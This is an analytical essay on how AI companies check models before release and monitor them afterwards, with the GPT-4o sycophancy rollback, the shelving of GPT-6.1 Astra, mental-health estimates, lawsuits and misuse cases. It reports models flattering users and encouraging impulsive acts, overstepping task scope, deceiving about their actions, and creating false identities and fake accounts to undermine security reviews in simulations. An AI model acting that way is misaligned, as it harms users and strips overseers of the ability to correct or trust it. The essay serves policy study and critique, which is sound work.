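A rule like that would have a weakness, because each model would be held only to the standard of the one before. If a successor to the August version of GPT-5 had scored 30% on mental health, it would have passed. The company would also need a minimum standard for harms that existing models handle badly.

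### What a published threshold adds

A capability threshold is usually a description rather than a score, so it also leaves room for judgement. But outsiders can see from it what the company has undertaken to do and check whether it did. With Astra, for example, they could object that OpenAI had not yet written the standard its safeguards had to meet. They can also criticise a score of 70.6% on harassment, but they can't say the company broke a rule.

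The three frameworks treat everyday harms in much the same way, except for persuasion. The companies differ more over deception, because a model that deceives its overseers could also contribute to a catastrophe.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a published threshold for self-harm, child safety, bias, harassment or emotional reliance? | No | No | No |
| Is there one for deception? | No, but sandbagging and undermining safeguards are Research Categories | Partly, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Partly, under stealth and situational awareness |
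| Where does the company deal with the unlisted harms? | Usage policies, the Model Spec, tests before release and monitoring | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts | Google's broader responsibility practices |
| Who can block a release because of them? | The framework names nobody; OpenAI has promised that its safety review can | The framework names nobody | The framework names nobody |
| What happens if a model fails a test for them? | OpenAI has promised to block launches over behaviour problems, but has set no pass mark | The framework does not cover this | The framework does not cover this |

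Anthropic keeps its framework narrow on purpose, but customers cannot use it to find out what would stop the company from releasing a model that encouraged self-harm.

OpenAI's entries in the last two rows date from May 2025, when it explained why it had released a model it should have held back.

### The decision to release the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

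OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good answers during training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from several sources:

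- **Safety tests.** The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release.
- **Offline tests.** The company ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
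- **Trial users.** A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour.

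The numbers were favourable, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. It withdrew the update within days and later described the decision to release it as "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial whether or not it was good for its users. Thumbs-up ratings also record how someone feels about an answer at the time, while the harm from bad encouragement may come days later. The testers instead assessed whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

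OpenAI staff emphasised different causes in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, blamed unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Both may be right, and in either case a test for sycophancy could have caught the problem if OpenAI had run it on the version users would get, including the system message.

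### OpenAI's promise to block launches

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said in fairly general terms that it would change its training, expand its tests and let more users try models before release. On 2 May 2025 it went further, promising that its safety review would formally consider hallucination (confident false statements), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. If necessary, it would block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good.

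This promise is strong in one respect, because it covers the situation of April 2025, when the numbers were good but the testers were uneasy, and allows their concerns to block a launch. But OpenAI did not say who would decide, how much unease would be enough, or whether it would tell the public about a blocked launch, so it would be hard to prove that the company had broken the promise.

Later releases suggest that OpenAI has kept this promise in part, and slowly at first. In the May 2025 post, OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance but did not yet test for it before deployment. It introduced the new test sets for emotional reliance with the October update, five months after the promise, when the August version of GPT-5 was already in use. By September 2026, the tests for teenagers that OpenAI reported at Astra's launch included emotional reliance.

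Adding a test is not the same as letting it stop a release, however. The better evidence on that point came later in September.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched that month. Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI had expected to use Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, from October. But Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

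*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The two faults are worse together because a person can't correct an agent's overstepping without finding out about it, and a deceptive agent may hide it.

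A capability threshold does not seem to have stopped the release, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating. The framework may have contributed to the decision, because one way to justify releasing such a model is to argue that it reliably follows instructions. But none of OpenAI's thresholds describes how honestly a model must report its own actions. The company stopped the release because of the model's behaviour, as it had promised to do in May 2025.

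The episode is good evidence that the promise has a practical effect in cases of deception. It is weaker evidence about personality, because the tests covered how an agent behaved at work, not how it treated a lonely or distressed person.

News reports disagreed about how final the decision was. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, while others wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions are reasonable. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI said it would build future versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. The decision affected one model rather than a whole generation, since OpenAI released other models with the same version number and lists both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on its website.

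Because OpenAI's bar is not public, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below it or whether the bar is in the right place. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own findings on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Jackson reports that the institute found the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

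OpenAI's own tests had found this model better aligned than its predecessor. The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because they measured different things, and the institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning because the model was not certain it was in a simulation and attacked targets it had said were real. One version of Astra failed OpenAI's tests and was not released, while another passed them but did badly on a government's tests. A published standard would at least let people argue about whether the second version should have passed.

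### Should these checks stay informal?

The best argument for informal checks is that many unlisted harms depend on context. A reply that comforts one person may discourage another from getting help. OpenAI made a related point about GPT-4o when it wrote that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The same difficulty arises with agents. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, but it lacks permission to open one of the files. The agent is not much use if it gives up at once, but getting around the restriction would be something nobody authorised. The right response may be to look for another legitimate solution and then ask, but it is hard to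 write a rule for how long the agent should look.

Publishing a pass mark could also make the test a less reliable measure of safety. A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every sensitive question, but then it wouldn't help a teenager who asks how to support a friend with an eating disorder. OpenAI therefore also measures unnecessary refusals. Companies might also train their models to do well on the published test without improving them much elsewhere.

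In the GPT-4o episode, the expert testers came closer to the truth than any of the measurements, which is one reason to use informal checks. A company that relied only on pass marks would have released the update with even less hesitation. But the testers' informal judgement was also easy to overrule, because they had no score to point to and no rule required anyone to answer them.

Discretion is most worrying when the company has money at stake. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. Companies have strong financial incentives to offer the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, competitors that are further behind have more to gain from ignoring a bad result.

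Some people suspected that OpenAI gave up the model to advertise how powerful its models are. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The timing also makes it unlikely, since the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. As the decision appears to have been costly, it is a more credible sign that the company takes its alignment tests seriously.

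OpenAI also made this decision under unusual scrutiny. Kobie notes that it followed a series of breaches by OpenAI's agents of outside systems, including an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. In April 2025, when few people were watching for sycophancy, OpenAI went ahead with a release despite mixed evidence. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI had changed its process in between. Still, if a check works best when the public is already worried, it would give little protection against a harm that nobody has noticed yet.

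Companies could remove some of this discretion without setting a numerical pass mark. A company could name the person who may block a release over a model's behaviour, require a written explanation whenever it overrules its testers, and publish that explanation with the system card. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain, before launching GPT-4o, why a favourable trial outweighed the testers' doubts.

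Jackson wants to go further and let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Officials would find emotional reliance as hard to measure as OpenAI does and might update their tests more slowly, but they would not lose customers by blocking a release.

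## What monitoring after release can detect and undo

A company that relies on monitoring to address a harm expects to notice and correct it before too many people suffer. To do this, it needs a signal, such as a complaint or a flagged conversation, and someone has to recognise that the signal points to a real problem. The company then has to act, for instance by closing an account or restoring an older model, and someone has to repair the damage already done.

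| Step | What a company can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Scan conversations automatically, collect complaints, take tips from outsiders | The company mostly sees what happens on its own service, and some harms leave no trace there |
| Recognition | Use classifiers and staff to judge whether the signal shows real harm | Innocent and harmful uses can look alike, and rare harms produce many false alarms |
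| Action | Block an answer, ban an account, change the model's instructions, roll back an update | Banned users can return, other users may depend on the model, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Repair | Warn victims, inform the police, help organisations secure their systems | Nobody can reverse a death or retrieve every copy of a stolen file |

Action is often the easiest step, because the model runs on computers the company controls. It is also the easiest to count. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. These figures don't measure how much harm the bans prevented or how many banned users opened new accounts.

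### The GPT-4o rollback

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released because trial users had liked it, is close to a best case for monitoring. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

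The first correction came three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal took five. Several things helped OpenAI. The change was sudden, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. It affected ordinary conversations, so a great many people saw it. OpenAI also had a better version ready to restore. If GPT-4o had behaved this way from the start, users would have had less to compare it with, and OpenAI might have had nothing better to restore.

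OpenAI was much slower to replace the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which stayed in use for about seven weeks although it handled hard mental health conversations badly. That fault appeared in only a small share of conversations, so it was harder to notice.

The rollback restored the model's earlier behaviour but could not undo what people had already done on its advice. For example, it could not reverse an impulsive resignation that the model had encouraged. It is hard to know how many people resigned this way, because conversations rarely include what the user did next.

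### Users in distress

Few conversations show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, so OpenAI has to look for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted those rates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
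|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot simply be added together.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used the guides to analyse real conversations. It warns that the results could change significantly as its methods improve. A detector for something rare also raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If it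 wrongly flagged two in a thousand, most of its flags would be mistakes. A company can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more people who need help.

The estimates are also weak evidence of how much harm ChatGPT does. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them. To distinguish the people ChatGPT harmed from those it helped or didn't affect, OpenAI would need to know what happened to them after they closed the app and how they would have fared without it.

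OpenAI had more success changing the model. It estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real use by about 65% for both suicide and self-harm and difficult mental health conversations, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. About a third of the earlier rate remains in the first two areas and a fifth in the last. The clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a satisfactory answer is partly a matter of opinion.

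Other safeguards have failed too. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. The company was also trying to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI published two updates in 2026, but neither gave new estimates of how many users are in distress. The first, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the October percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning. The company also planned to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. Parents who use its parental controls already receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

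The second update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), dealt with warning signs that emerge gradually. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations when they may bear on a serious risk. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, which protects users' privacy but could make a user's decline over many months harder to see.

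#### The lawsuits

By December 2026 a California judge was coordinating 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If so, OpenAI's systems had a signal for several weeks and either did not recognise it or did not act on it.

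These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court. The company also argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that features designed to create emotional intimacy are product defects.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger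 users.

Lawsuits can alert a company and the public to problems that internal monitoring missed or that nobody acted on, but they come late. The Lebanese boy's family filed its case almost six months after his death, partly because it waited three months for information from local investigators. A court could not undo his death, but it could award the family compensation and order changes that protect other users.

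### Catching deliberate misuse

People who misuse a model on purpose usually try to hide it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion and political propaganda. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they do not show how quickly it catches a typical offender.

Some of the misuse lasted for weeks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, stole AI access keys from companies they had hacked. Programs use these keys to send requests to a model, and the key's owner pays, so the criminals' activity looked like a legitimate customer's and cost them nothing. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month to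 run a campaign against European political parties and media.

Neither figure is exactly the time from first abuse to ban, since the owner of a stolen key might cancel it before Anthropic notices the abuse. Still, weeks are much longer than the attacks take. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. At another victim, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. When attackers work that fast, a monitor that takes even a day to respond will mostly protect later victims, not the current one.

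Anthropic banned accounts, improved its detection methods and alerted the authorities and victims, but it could not get the data back. The criminals had taken more than a terabyte from one technology company and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. The activist had copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions, and had built a site on the dark web where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name. The activist had also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect its systems.

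#### Propaganda and outside tips

Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while people are planning it and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency was using to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which had attracted little attention.

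That advantage ends once the material leaves Anthropic's service. The company first identified a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, when the operation was already broadcasting every day through a local radio station. Another operation spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election in September 2025. The cases in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 onwards, so the company seems to have acted at least two months after the vote. A ban that late could not affect the election, though it could prevent later propaganda.

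#### Images

Monitoring also cannot delete the copies of an image on other people's devices, even when it detects an upload. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. Someone had already identified these images, but people still had copies to upload.

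### Monitoring for listed harms

Companies use many of the same tools against the harms on their lists. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for defending against biological and similar weapons describes some of them. One set of classifiers would score each answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower monitoring would then examine completed answers, perhaps with a small model passing suspicious cases to a stronger one. Staff would retrain the classifiers to catch newly discovered jailbreaks, and could adjust the model's instructions if a fix was not ready. The plan was not binding, and the details may have changed, but Anthropic still uses classifiers.

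Only classifiers that run while the model is answering can keep dangerous information from the user. Later layers detect it after the user has read it, but they can still be useful, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon must also obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may take months. Police could intervene in that time if the company recognises the danger and knows who the user is. There may be much less time to stop a hacker, who could use a working attack the same day.

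The check before release is partly a forecast of how well monitoring will work. A company can attack its own classifiers and measure how often the attacks succeed, but it can't test jailbreaks that nobody has invented. So it has to argue that its defences together will stop most attempts and that staff will fix new weaknesses quickly enough. Monitoring then shows whether the forecast was right, at least for the attempts it detects.

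Anthropic's 2026 cases show how hard it can be to recognize misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had described five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biology that might help in weapons development. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Even after investigating, Anthropic was uncertain about their aims. It banned the accounts, but the researchers kept whatever they had already learned. The bans were still reasonable, because a mistaken ban harms a scientist far less than a mistaken approval could harm everyone else.

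The five cases are evidence that Anthropic can find people who misuse Claude in this way, and that some of them get past the first defences. Nobody knows how many others Anthropic has missed.

#### Google's rule for updating safety cases

Under Google's written procedure, its safety cases, risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated" after a release in response to monitoring, including reports of incidents in the areas its framework covers. Any material update to a safety case goes to the internal body that reviews such decisions.

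Updating a safety case after release is a good principle, because the case can rest on an assumption that later turns out to be false. Suppose Google accepted a model because testers could get past its defences in only 1% of attempts, and users then found a jailbreak that worked half the time. Google's original reason for accepting the risk would no longer hold. But its procedure sets no deadline for updating the case and does not require Google to restrict the model during the review. OpenAI's guidelines for training are firmer, since an unanswered high-priority alert automatically pauses the training run.

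Google also aims to share information with governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This could help others limit the damage, although Google decides whether the risk meets that description.

### What companies could and could not undo

The cases differ in how long the problem lasted, but in each the company had much more control over its own service than over the results.

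| Case | How long it lasted | What the company could change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | Five days from the start of the rollout to full reversal | The model's behaviour | Decisions people had made on its advice |
| GPT-5's poor answers to people in distress | About seven weeks in the default model | The model's behaviour, for the most part | Any harm to people who had received bad answers |
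| The Lebanese boy's conversations, as his family alleges | Several weeks | Safeguards for later users | His death |
| ShinyHunters' use of one stolen key | About three weeks | The criminals' access | Stolen data and copies of it |
| The activist's campaign | A month | The activist's access | A public database of people's political ties |
| Biological research in disguise | No published figure | The researchers' access | What they had learned |

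### Harms that give no signal

All of these cases were discovered because someone noticed an unusual conversation, an intrusion or a death. Some harms may produce nothing unusual. A user who gets biased career advice, for example, sees only her own answer and has no reason to complain. People who become too dependent on a chatbot may be its most satisfied users, so the company would see high ratings and no sign of a problem.

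A harm can be large in total but spread too thinly for monitoring to detect. About 10 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be 80,000 deaths a year among 800 million users even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, there would be 800 more deaths, but the total would also shift with users' ages, countries and circumstances, so nobody could identify the extra 800 from the total. Monitoring would also fail to show it if ChatGPT were preventing 800 deaths a year.

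To find out whether a model changes people's relationships or judgement, researchers would need to compare similar groups of people who used different models, or none, and follow them long enough for changes to appear. Scanning more conversations would not be enough. Companies can compare answers or ratings between two versions in a few days, but these changes may take years to appear, by which time the company will probably have replaced both versions.

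Monitoring also tends to find what the company has already thought to look for. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Although these conversations were all on its own service, OpenAI wrote that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### Withdrawing a popular model

Even when a company recognises a problem, it may be reluctant to withdraw the model. The harm may fall on a small share of users while most others find the model useful, and businesses may have built products around it. Rolling back to an older version may reduce that harm but bring back faults that the update had fixed.

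Emotional attachment can make a release harder to undo, because the people most at risk from a model may be those who most want to keep it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Their wishes deserve some weight, since losing a familiar source of support could itself hurt a vulnerable person. But the company also earns money from these customers, so it has a financial incentive to conclude that their attachment is good for them.

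The April 2025 rollback avoided most of these difficulties because it came within days. Few people can have grown attached to the new personality, and users got back a model they already knew. A rollback would have been much harder after a year of use.

A company can sometimes fix the dangerous part without withdrawing the whole model. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This protects people in distress while everyone else keeps the model they prefer, but it relies on detectors that sometimes miss the distress.

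### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report to the state once it takes effect.

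The Californian act covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

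New York's act takes much the same approach. Both laws mainly cover the harms on the companies' lists, and most of the cases above would probably not qualify under either. The GPT-4o update involved neither stolen weights nor a loss of control in the usual sense. The suicides and the ShinyHunters thefts seem to fall outside the definition of a catastrophic risk, since the deaths were separate incidents and people directed the thefts.

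The deadlines could still help with the incidents they cover. A government that learns within three days that a model has escaped its developer's control can warn other companies or protect likely targets. But the deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, and the cases of the stolen keys and the boy's conversations suggest that much of the delay comes before then.

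## What reversibility means and why it bears on the timing of checks

Monitoring can replace a check before release only if someone can repair the harm afterwards. OpenAI's release of its GPT-4o update was only partly reversible, because the company could withdraw the update but could not undo decisions people had already made on its advice.

### Undoing a release, a harm or a change in society

Reversibility involves three separate questions: whether the company can undo the release, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether society can return to its earlier course.

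A company can undo a release only if it still controls the model's weights, as it does when it hosts the model on its own computers. Regulators may also be able to force a withdrawal, but this would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, including by recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

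Whether a harm can be undone is a separate question, which depends on what happened to the victims. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if the available remedies are inadequate, as when a court awards money for a death.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It depends on how much an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and how much they could reverse it if they tried. A false rumour may fade once a model stops repeating it, but a security flaw that a model wrote into a hospital's software will remain until someone finds and removes it, even if the model is no longer in use.

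Irreversibility is harder to define for a society's course. Roughly, a change is irreversible if people permanently lose options they used to have. Voters who fall for a propaganda campaign can usually choose another government at the next election, but not if the winner abolishes elections. Slower changes can have a similar effect. If hospitals relied on a model to read scans for twenty years and stopped training radiologists, withdrawing the model would not bring the radiologists back. Irreversible changes are not always bad, and people rarely want to reverse the ones that improve their lives.

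The answers to the three questions can differ, as some invented cases show:

| Case | Can the company undo the release? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can society return to its earlier course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model wrongly rejects loan applications for a month | Yes | Mostly, if the bank finds and compensates the applicants | Yes |
| A hosted model persuades a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he dies | Yes | No | Yes |
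| Students use a downloadable model to cheat in an exam | No | Mostly, if they sit another exam | Probably |
| A hosted model helps someone design a new weapon and publish the instructions | Yes | There may be no victims yet | No, because others have the instructions |

The last case is the most difficult for a company that relies on monitoring, because the company could withdraw the model before anyone was hurt and still leave the world permanently more dangerous.

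A reversible harm can be undone only if someone notices it in time. A bank may be able to stop a fraudulent payment on the same day, but not after the thief has withdrawn the cash. The loan applicants in the table might get their money if the bank discovers the fault within a month. After five years, some will have lost a house or a business that compensation cannot easily replace. How quickly a company must notice a problem therefore depends on how long the harm can still be repaired.

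### Lost options and seriousness

Environmental lawyers and economists have argued about irreversibility for much longer than AI companies have. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) first notes that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time moves in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get that time back. People who worry about irreversible harm must therefore mean something narrower.

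People who call a harm irreversible may mean partly that it is serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions, whereas losing a large forest full of wildlife might. On this view, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier", which makes a serious harm worse and hardly matters for a trivial one. Sunstein compares it to the rule in American courts that someone seeking an emergency order to stop a project must show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

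Sunstein's other meaning of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns lost options. Someone who makes an irreversible choice loses the chance to decide later, when more information may be available. That chance has value, and people often give something up to keep it. A couple who are unsure whether they want another child may go to some trouble to keep the possibility open. If divorce is difficult, people have more reason to be careful before they marry.

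The two meanings support different conclusions about AI. If a harm is serious, a company should spend more on preventing it, but that does not settle when to spend the money, and faster monitoring might be a better investment. Lost options directly affect timing, because they give the company a reason to delay the irreversible step until it knows more.

Sunstein also thinks that both meanings leave out the uniqueness of what is lost. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that no amount of money or other wildlife is equivalent to it, not just that the loss is large or that they would have liked more time to decide. As Sunstein acknowledges, this does not settle what a regulator should do, but it is a reason to be cautious about any calculation that puts deaths and a model's commercial benefits on a single scale.

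American environmental law already links irreversibility to the timing of a check. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed project would involve. Courts have insisted that agencies do this early enough to consider the effects before making those commitments. The law requires an explanation before the agency acts, and mostly leaves the decision to the agency. Anthropic's Risk Reports also rely on explanation, but the company may publish one after it has released the model.

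### The definition in the EU's code of practice

The EU has a more recent definition, written for AI, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

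The code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the most advanced models and describes what makes a risk "systemic". A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. The chapter also lists six contributing characteristics, one of which is "difficult or impossible to reverse". This applies to risks that create "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or permanent changes.

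This definition is sensibly broad. It treats reversibility as a matter of how hard a harm is to repair, so a harm can count as irreversible even if people could eventually repair it. It also seems to cover both changes to society and injuries to particular people. However, it doesn't mention whether the company can withdraw the model, and it starts once the risk has materialised, so it doesn't consider how long anyone takes to notice.

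Speed is a separate trait in the code. A risk has "high velocity" if it can materialise quickly enough to outpace the measures against it. OpenAI's fifth criterion also covers speed and permanence, but OpenAI tracks a risk only if it has at least one of the two, whereas a risk can be systemic under the code with neither.

Companies use the trait when they decide which risks are systemic, but they must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could not leave out manipulation by arguing that its effects are easy to reverse. The trait does not determine when a company must check a model. The code requires a full assessment of every systemic risk before the model goes on the market, monitoring after release, and lighter tests throughout the model's life.

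Irreversibility affects one of the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Death is also irreversible, so permanence alone cannot explain why its deadline is longer. A more likely reason is that an electricity grid failure may go on to hurt more people, so a government that hears about it early can still do a lot to limit the damage.

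### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have a precise way to work out when an irreversible choice is worth delaying. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Sunstein describes their example, in which the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't undo logging if they later learn that the forest was worth far more than the timber.

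Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that a rational person who expects to know more before making later choices will make a more reversible choice today, according to Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996). Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for this in an experiment. Their finding suggests that people grasp the idea in a simple setting, but it doesn't show that companies follow it when money is at stake.

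The benefit of waiting is called quasi-option value. The OECD, in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It depends on three conditions:

- **Uncertainty.** Someone who already knows the consequences has nothing to learn.
- **Irreversibility.** If a choice is easy to reverse, it may be better to act now and correct any mistake later.
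- **Learning.** If no new information will arrive, waiting only postpones the same decision.

#### A worked example

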